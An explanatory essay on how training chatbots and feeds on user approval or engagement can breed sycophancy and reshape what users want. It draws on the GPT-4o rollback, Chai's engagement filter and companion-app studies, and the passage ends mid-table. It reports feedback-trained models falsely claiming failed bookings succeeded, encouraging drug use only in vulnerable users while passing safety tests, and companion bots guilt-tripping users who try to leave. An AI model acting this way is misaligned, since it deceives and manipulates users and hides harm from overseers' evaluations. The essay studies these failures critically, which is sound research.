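# How AI systems optimised for approval or engagement can weaken human scrutiny and change what users want

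## What it means to optimise an AI system for approval or engagement

Companies that run chatbots and recommendation feeds record how people react to them and use those records to decide how the next version should behave. Some records, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, show that a person liked an output. Others show only that the person kept using the product. Optimising a system for approval or engagement means adjusting it, or choosing between versions of it, to raise these measures. This often improves the product, because people tend to like answers that help them, but they sometimes also like answers that don't.

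Suppose a user shows an assistant her plan to open a café with her savings. The plan assumes 200 customers a day, on a street where the café next door serves 60, and it sets nothing aside for the slow first months. The assistant could praise the concept, suggest a name and offer to draft a menu, or it could ask where the figure of 200 comes from. If she has to rate both answers on the spot, she may well prefer the praise, even though the question could keep her from losing the money. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a similar real exchange. A Reddit user recounted that ChatGPT had called a gag business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, around the time of an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model that OpenAI soon withdrew. A single anecdote about a joke cannot show how common the behaviour was.

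### How feedback shapes a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. Developers train the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a scoring process rates the answers, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's scores cover correctness, safety and helpfulness, as well as whether users like the answer.

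People cannot rate every answer that training produces, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings. This is the reward model, and its score stands in for the human reaction. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of the social chatbots it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, use a standard version known as the Bradley–Terry model. A rater sees two answers, A and B, to the same conversation x and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts those numbers until they fit the choices on record:

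P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies, A and B, have the same score, the reward model predicts that raters will pick each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. So if raters prefer praise for the café to a question about its customers 73 per cent of the time, a well-fitted reward model scores the praise about one point higher, and training the chatbot to earn higher scores pushes it towards praise. The café's actual prospects affect the scores only through what the raters noticed about them.

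Feedback can shape a product even when it isn't used in training. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which it gives a candidate model to a small share of users and compares thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that repeatedly choosing models this way could favour those that retain users, even if nobody trained them to. The post's claim that retention and engagement are the main measures in such tests is a guess about company practice, though a reasonable one.

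### Approval signals and engagement signals

An approval signal records that a user or rater liked an output. An engagement signal records how much people use the system, such as the length of a conversation, return visits, or retention over weeks. Nie and colleagues tried five signals from users in building Meta's chatbots, only one of which, whether the user sends another message, measures engagement. The table gives their interpretation of that signal and three others, and the last column adds a rival explanation for each.

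| Signal | Type | What Nie and colleagues take it to show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another message within 10 minutes | Engagement | Engaging, satisfying content | A wrong or incomplete answer that forces a follow-up |
| "Thumbs up" reaction | Approval | A helpful or accurate answer | A pleasing answer that the user has not checked |
| "Love" reaction | Approval | High quality and emotional resonance | Flattery |
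| "Thumbs down" reaction | Approval (negative) | A poor, inaccurate or unhelpful answer | A correct answer that the user did not want to hear |

Meta's team found the raw user signals noisy, so it took its main reward from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. From the user signals, it kept only predictions of whether a user would give a "thumbs up" or send another message, and used these to help select training examples. Its stated target was still product engagement. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, by as much as 19.4 per cent on the team's measure of depth. Developers can therefore deliberately increase engagement, but we cannot tell from a week of usage data whether the users were better off.

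Distinguishing approval from engagement matters for diagnosis, but optimising for one can also increase the other. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, which they sorted into signs of progress (the user reports an insight, or having acted on one), reactions to the chatbot (appreciation, agreement, complaint) and engagement (message length, returning within some days). They then replayed 1,500 real conversation openings with simulated users. Picking replies for their predicted effect on return visits achieved less than half the gain in predicted retention that a mixture of signals did. A return several days later carries little information about which of two sentences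 was better. Picking replies to make the user agree with the chatbot achieved 95 per cent of the mixture's gain.

So a developer who wants retention might get most of it by pursuing approval. However, when the simulated chatbot pursued favourable reactions, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. These results come from simulated people and a predicted outcome, and would need repeating with real users before anyone relied on the exact figure.

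### Does behaviour reveal what people want?

The use of these signals rests on an idea from economics called revealed preference. If a person picks one option over another, economists infer that she prefers it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) credits the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. The alternative is to ask people what they want, which yields stated preferences. Asking also has defects, since people misreport their preferences and the wording of a question can sway them.

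A considered preference is what a person would endorse after informed reflection, rather than what her behaviour shows at a given moment. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) gives the conditions as adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. The café owner may enjoy the praise but, on reflection, prefer to have heard about the customers.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants a refill. The guest may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, who together go through a feed item by item. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, against W for doing something else. After each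 item the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once that interest has run out, the impulsive self still carries on to another item with probability p. The expected results are:

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform altogether.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. The average session then lasts 6 items and the user gains 1.5. If the platform makes its feed harder to put down, so that p rises to 0.7, sessions grow to just over 7 items but the gain drops to about 0.2. If it instead finds material that stays interesting for longer, so that q rises to 0.84, sessions also grow to just over 7 items but the gain climbs to about 2.1. A dashboard of session lengths would look nearly the same in both cases. With q still at 0.8, raising p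 to 0.75 makes the user quit, after being a heavy user until then. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants its users to benefit, but it can still mistake longer sessions for greater benefit if it infers what users want directly from their behaviour.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, raised this problem in practice years before chatbots did. A feed has to choose from a vast number of items for someone who usually hasn't said what she is looking for, and clicks are plentiful. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry largely gave up systems that drew on users' own ratings because those ratings predicted behaviour less well. That test is biased towards clicks, because it judges ratings by how well they predict clicks. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement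 to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply to a post because it angers them or watch a video out of temptation, and that an explicit "like" is better evidence of value than a click. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find by theory and simulation that ranking for engagement can deprive users of much of the benefit a platform could have given them. They also find that mixing riskier items in among the popular ones helps people discover things they value, with little loss of engagement.

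Companies still optimise AI systems for engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, now rewards its recommender for long-term engagement and retention. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are still a form of revealed preference, measured over a longer period, but they are a better measure than minutes per session. There is also a serious case for using them, since, as Zhu and colleagues note, nobody benefits from a mental-health service without returning to it. They also cite an association between use of one such service, Ash, and improvement in depression scores. But people also return to things they wish they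 could stop using, and a count of visits does not separate them from people who return because they benefit.

### Scrutiny, friction and sycophancy

Scrutiny means questioning and checking what a system says or does before relying on it. Someone who dismisses everything a chatbot produces is not scrutinising it, because they reject sound warnings along with empty praise without checking either. A person exercising scrutiny accepts some answers and rejects others on their merits. Taking advice therefore doesn't prove that scrutiny has failed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, holds that deference is not harmful in itself, and that what matters is whether it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values.

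Friction is any effort, delay or disagreement between a user's request and an accepted result. A page that loads slowly is friction, and so is a stock warning that most new businesses fail. Both only inconvenience the café owner, because neither tells her anything about her café. The question about her 200 customers also slows her down, but it bears on her decision and gives her a chance to change it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues for an optional chatbot mode built around long-term well-being. To keep useful friction from becoming paternalism, it argues, the assistant should justify its pushback and the user should be able to overrule it. It also argues that retention goals and usage-based pricing reward low-friction exchanges. A thumbs-down doesn't protect useful friction, because it looks the same whether the user was annoyed by a pointless delay or by a pertinent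 question.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Agreeing with a good plan is not sycophantic, and a measure that penalised all agreement would favour a chatbot that disagreed with everyone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an automated grader that labels the user's claim, with categories such as valid, refuted or contested, before assessing the reply. The grader flags a reply that fails to challenge a claim in need of correction, and it counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error, inappropriate pushback.

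### The suspected loop

Put together, these ideas suggest a cycle in which people's reactions shape a system and the system in turn shapes their reactions:

1. Developers score the system on users' reactions.
2. Through training or selection, the system learns what raises the score.
3. Users' wants and judgements change as they deal with it.
4. Users check its output less.
5. Their reactions become a worse guide to quality, and developers use those reactions in the next round.

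Each step is a separate empirical claim, and a system can show one without the others. The companies' own accounts document the scoring, but what the systems learn from it is less settled. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of three collections of human choices between answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer only somewhat more often than the less agreeable one (35.5 against 24.9 per cent of comparisons in one collection, 15.8 against 14.3 per cent in another). The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Sycophancy can also grow without user reactions. The same researchers increased it modestly in a small model by training it against an automated judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness. However, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up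 at above-average rates. The severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Changes in users are harder to establish. A music service can learn a listener's taste exactly without changing it, although simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) show that some recommendation policies would move tastes away from how they would otherwise develop. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) reports on experiments, led by researchers at Stanford University, in which talking to an over-affirming chatbot left people more convinced that they were right. People who are more convinced don't necessarily check less, and checking less can be sensible when a tool has proved reliable. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that fluent,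 confident, single answers discourage people from verifying them, which is plausible but needs direct tests.

In at least one large product, users' reactions do feed into the next model. Nie and colleagues rebuild one of their training sets from the latest user traffic at every update. Engagement tests cannot show whether the reactions in that traffic grow less informative over time. A developer could prevent users who stop checking answers from spoiling the next round of training data by having independent raters who check the facts supply the scores.

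## How approval becomes a training target and what systems learn from it

Developers have to combine the several scores they give each answer into one number, because a training update can only push towards higher values of a single number. When some of an answer's scores are high and others are low, how developers combine them determines which kind of answer the model will give more often.

### One number from several scores

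The simplest combination is a weighted average. Take one score for quality and one for user approval, and let w be the share of the reward that comes from approval:

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose the café owner's assistant can either ask about her 200 customers a day or praise her plan. In this invented example, the candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w in the total and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w, so they tie at w = 0.375. At a weight of 0.35, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. At 0.40, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin. A small change in the weight can therefore switch which answer training favours.

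The tipping point is the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality gap and the approval gap, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5). It falls as the two answers' quality scores get closer. If the grader misses the flaws in the café plan and gives the praise a quality score of 0.75, flattery scores higher overall at any approval weight above about 0.09. So with the same weights, a model could stay candid about arithmetic, where a grader spots errors easily, but learn to flatter users about business plans and first novels.

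Small changes can also combine to favour flattery when none does so alone. Suppose a developer rewards quality at full weight and adds an approval signal at half weight. The candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, at 1.0 to 0.95. A colleague separately tests a different signal that favours the same pleasing answers, also at half weight, and gets the same result. When they ship both changes together, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.4 to 1.2.

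### Chai Research's engagement filter

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early account of rewarding a chatbot for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies as slow and expensive. The researchers instead used pseudo-labels, which a program infers from what users do. The program marked a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as a failure if the user pressed the button to generate a different one.

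They trained a reward model on these labels without changing the chatbot itself. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Developers call this best-of-N sampling. It's an easy way to test what a reward model can do, because the chatbot doesn't have to be retrained.

Irvine and colleagues tested the filter on live users and report conversations up to 70 per cent longer than without it, although the largest gain in the paper's tables is 51 per cent. (The paper is rough and still has an "X" in place of some numbers.) They also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The best version of the filter raised the share of people still using the app on day 30 by just over 30 per cent, relative to a group without it.

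The interesting part is how the gains differed with the label, because the filter that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

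Even a company that openly pursues engagement has to decide what kind of engagement it wants. People will continue a chat even if it doesn't make them want to return, much like the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Star ratings were a weak guide on this app, though low ratings were more informative than high ones. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. A reward model that predicted only whether a reply would avoid a one-star rating lengthened conversations by about 9 per cent.

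Irvine and colleagues also deliberately slowed the chatbot down, and found that one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3 per cent and two seconds by 6 per cent. A developer who scores a system on conversation length therefore has a reason to remove anything that makes users wait, which could include time the system spends checking its answer. The Chai team didn't test that trade-off or report what the winning replies had in common. It assumed that people talk longer because they enjoy themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter picked wittier replies, more flattering ones or ones that made it awkward to leave.

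### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's trouble came mainly from training for approval. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months by combining many adjustments that its teams had tested separately. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI later wrote that these changes included an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This matches the pattern of the two half-weight signals above, although OpenAI neither gives its weights nor explains what the primary signal measured.

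Users' reactions mattered again when OpenAI chose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how engineers produced many candidate versions. The handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it the next day.

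Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and found it too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its pre-launch checks, and it followed the metrics and launched HH.

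The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about a day. Users got back the version from late March, but this was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time had made the model too sycophantic.

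The thumbs signal probably contributed to the failure, though we don't know how much. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the employees who investigated it told the Times reporters that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But these explanations all come from inside one company, which described its own assessment as early. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, and it suspects that the memory feature made the problem worse in some cases.

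The evidence about testing is firmer. OpenAI tested HH on real users, measuring what they preferred and whether they returned. The results were favourable, but OpenAI withdrew the model within days. The people who complained may have differed from those in the test. Users may also enjoy a compliment in one answer but tire of compliments in every answer, which a side-by-side comparison of two replies would miss.

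OpenAI said it would respond by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but not all do. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day. Fortune puts that at about 100,000 people, which may be too low because it assumes 100 million daily users, while the Times investigation reports hundreds of millions. These people had used the model for a long time and were satisfied with it, so they would raise its score on a measure of long-term satisfaction whether or not it was good for them.

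### Training on nothing but thumbs

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its experience what user feedback does by itself. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly, using a setup equivalent to w = 1 in the formula above.

Their method, a repeated version of a technique called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits the feedback that companies collect for free. KTO doesn't need pairs of answers to compare, only single answers marked good or bad, which is what a thumb provides. Each round went as follows:

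1. The chatbot, a small safety-trained model from Meta called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered simulated users.
2. Another language model played those users and rated the answers.
3. The researchers kept the conversations with especially high or low ratings, as stand-ins for thumbs-up and thumbs-down.
4. KTO made answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely, and the updated chatbot went into the next round.

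They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, in four kinds of conversation where they expected trouble.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the wish | Encourage it, sometimes with tips on how to go about it |
| Booking: the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | No mention of the error | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
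| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and has a good time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics: the question gives away the user's opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Nobody instructed the chatbot to lie, but its answers vary at random, and occasionally one glossed over a failed booking. The simulated user rated that answer higher, and the next update made such answers more common. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, developed similar harmful behaviour.

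It's unrealistic that everyone would reward bad advice in the therapy conversations, so Williams and colleagues had only 2 per cent of the simulated users give good ratings for encouragement to do harm. The chatbot learned to encourage those users to do harm and to give everyone else proper advice.

Such a small group is enough because a chatbot gets the most approval by treating the two kinds of user differently. Suppose 98 out of 100 users reward an honest warning and 2 reward encouragement. A chatbot that always warns gets 98 thumbs-up, one that always encourages gets 2, and one that can tell the users apart and responds accordingly gets all 100. In the experiment, the background information described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, which made them easy to spot. The researchers found the same result when they left that description out.

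This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average scores. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often looked normal on these tests.

Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, helped less than the researchers expected. It barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

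The other remedy was to use a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which a user will discover sooner or later, because few people would suspect that a remark about the weather was meant to hide a broken tool. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter caught most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

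Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer, but the finding suggests that people may not catch the problem by reading it.

### Do real users give such feedback?

These experiments used simulated users instead of people. The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, so they decided in advance that harmful answers would sometimes be rewarded. They concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic. The experiments show how a model responds to exploitable feedback, but we can't learn from simulations alone how much of the feedback on a real product is exploitable.

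Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion needs only a small minority of such users, as the 2 per cent experiment shows. They also argue that real feedback would be flawed because people like to hear that they're right, rate advice before they see its consequences, and can't see what the system did behind the scenes. They say that repeating the experiment on real people would be costly and, in settings like drug use, hard to defend ethically. They also cite a concurrent study with human evaluators, in which training taught models to pass off wrong answers as right.

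The objection is weakest against the booking case, because any user who can't see that a booking failed will at first be pleased with a false confirmation, however level-headed she is.

The targeting result is harder to apply to real products. The simulated users rated consistently, whereas Meta's team found real user signals noisy, and a commercial chatbot also trains on scores other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both differences should weaken the effect, but these experiments can't show by how much.

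Votes on public forums give some evidence of what people reward. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with other answers to the same question. Higher-ranked answers tended to have more emotional appeal and more striking expression, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with rank. If chatbot users vote in the same way, training on their votes could remove the claims and evidence that readers need to check an answer. This assumption is uncertain, because forum votes also depend on who sees an answer and when. Language models asked to write more engaging answers added more explicit reasoning, which suggests that a model could learn forum users' preferences from their votes even if it didn't start with them.

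### Keeping people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, show what engagement-seeking behaviour can look like in a finished product. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

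- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- acting as though the user needs permission to leave, for instance by describing the character grabbing her arm

Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one tactic. The rates were 59 per cent at PolyBuzz, 57 per cent at Talkie, 31 per cent at Replika, 26.5 per cent at Character.ai and 13.5 per cent at Chai. The sixth app, the wellness product Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31 per cent. GPT-4o played the user, and the goodbye came from a prepared list after only four exchanges, although the abstract refers to real farewells. The apps did generate the replies, but people with a long history on an app may get different ones.

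To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion built for the study for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the plain goodbye, they stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average.

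In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many wrote back out of politeness. The simplest of Chai's 2023 rules treated any further message as a sign of an engaging reply, so even "You can't stop me" would have counted as a success in the training data.

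A company that follows such a signal may be hurting itself. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Chai's own figures had already shown that long conversations do not necessarily mean people will keep using an app.

The audit can't show where the behaviour came from. It may have come from training on engagement, from the instructions that companies give their characters, or from the fiction and role-play in the models' training text, where dramatic goodbyes are common. Chai is the only company here with a published record of optimising for conversation length, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that used these tactics. Chai's 2025 system may have had little in common with its 2023 one, but the low rate is still a reason not to infer a training method from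 a chatbot's behaviour.

### Commercial pressure and stated aims

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, whether users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Concern for users sometimes came second. After a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst social and mental outcomes, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the idea made no progress for months, partly because some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The study also couldn't establish that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, since unhappy people may chat more.

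OpenAI did give up some approval for safety. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users disliked it for that. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that included a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

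In December Altman went further and declared a "code red" in a memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT but hadn't specified which fixes came first. A week later, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that OpenAI now put ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. Their Wall Street Journal reporting is also the source of the memo's much-repeated call for "better use of user signals".

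Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean more engagement, with more sycophancy as a result. The phrase could equally describe an effort to discount the thumbs-up that people give to flattery. Another line that Tangermann quotes is clearer. Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. Those preferences are an approval signal, so a company that trains to climb the leaderboard is training for approval.

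Advertising could add to the pressure, because a user who sees ads brings in more money the longer she chats, while a subscriber on a flat fee costs the company more. *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*, from Gizmodo, notes that the December memo postponed OpenAI's advertising work, although a beta version of the Android app already contained references to ads. Among the companion apps, advertising wasn't consistently associated with more manipulation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues audited them, and they had the two highest manipulation rates and the lowest of the five.

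OpenAI's stated policy is to judge ChatGPT by whether users return, not by time spent, an aim that a spokesperson described to the Times reporters as "healthy engagement". Even if the company is sincere, this policy rules out little. HH won its A/B test because users preferred its answers and came back the next day, not because of minutes per session. A company can renounce time spent as a measure and still select models for user preference and return visits.

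After the rollback, OpenAI made a more relevant commitment to test for sycophancy before launches and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when A/B results look good. That would stop a repeat of April 2025 if the company keeps to it when a rival is gaining ground. OpenAI and Meta acknowledge having used users' reactions in training, but their accounts leave out how much weight those reactions were given. Outsiders therefore have to infer from a chatbot's answers which side of the tipping point it is on.

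## How a system can raise its score by changing what users want

Users' reactions can mislead a developer even when the developer weights them correctly. People often have conflicting desires, so what they do on an app may differ from what they would choose on reflection. Using the app can also change what they want, and the system then earns high ratings from people whose tastes it has altered.

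### When more engagement means less benefit

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self can keep the user scrolling after the reflective self has lost interest. The researchers use "moreishness" for p, the chance that the impulsive self carries on to another item. With the earlier figures (v = 1.5, q = 0.8, and W = 1 for doing something else), sessions are longest when p is about 0.71. They average 7.5 items, and the user gains nothing. The researchers prove that when only p varies, the value that makes sessions longest always leaves the user with zero benefit, whatever the other figures are.

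Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose the average value of an item rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. The user gains 2.5 from a 5-item session when p is 0, and 4.0 from a session of about 6 items when p is 0.55. Her gain shrinks as p rises further, and is almost zero when p reaches 0.87, although her session has grown to nearly 12 items. So longer sessions go with larger gains only up to a point, and session lengths alone don't show where that point is.

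A platform can raise engagement while leaving users worse off, even when nobody feels tempted to keep watching. Suppose a user wants to know how to pair her earphones with her phone, and each video takes up time worth 1 to her. If one clear video is worth 4, she watches it, gains 3 and leaves. If the platform instead offers vague videos worth 1.5 each and she needs four of them on average, she gains only 2, but her session is four times as long. A chatbot that gave out its answer in instalments would raise its message count in the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, within their model, if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either tempt her more to keep going or hold her longer with items of lower value.

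They also prove a more reassuring result. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. To find out whether its content is like that, a platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, so any excess reveals p. (The excess would make a poor target, because a user who has quit in disgust has none.)

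This model assumes that the reflective self's verdict is the user's real interest, and that p, q and v stay the same however much she consumes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in addiction, past consumption also changes what later consumption is worth. A model of addiction therefore has to let preferences change.

### A reward function that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It has states, actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

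The standard version has one fixed reward function. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, lets it change. It consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states θ of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

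One action by an AI system can change both the world and the standard by which a person judges it. The term "cognitive state" covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because developers' methods for learning rewards can't cleanly separate them.

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy content. At each step, he gives the system 10 points for leaving him alone or takes away 100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into an enthusiast, and he then gives 100 points for each one after that. Over three steps, converting Bob earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 30. A system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore convert him, although he would have hated the idea of being converted beforehand.

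Most people change more slowly, as in this invented case. The café owner has opened her café and consults her assistant once a week. She wants it to test her plans, and she rates a session of hard questions 6. If the assistant reassures her instead, she finds the first three sessions lacking in substance and rates each one 4. By then she has come to want reassurance, and she rates every later session 9. Judged by her initial preference, those later sessions are worth only 2 each, because she has stopped bringing the awkward figures.

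| Number of sessions | Questions | Reassurance, by her ratings at the time | Reassurance, by her initial preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
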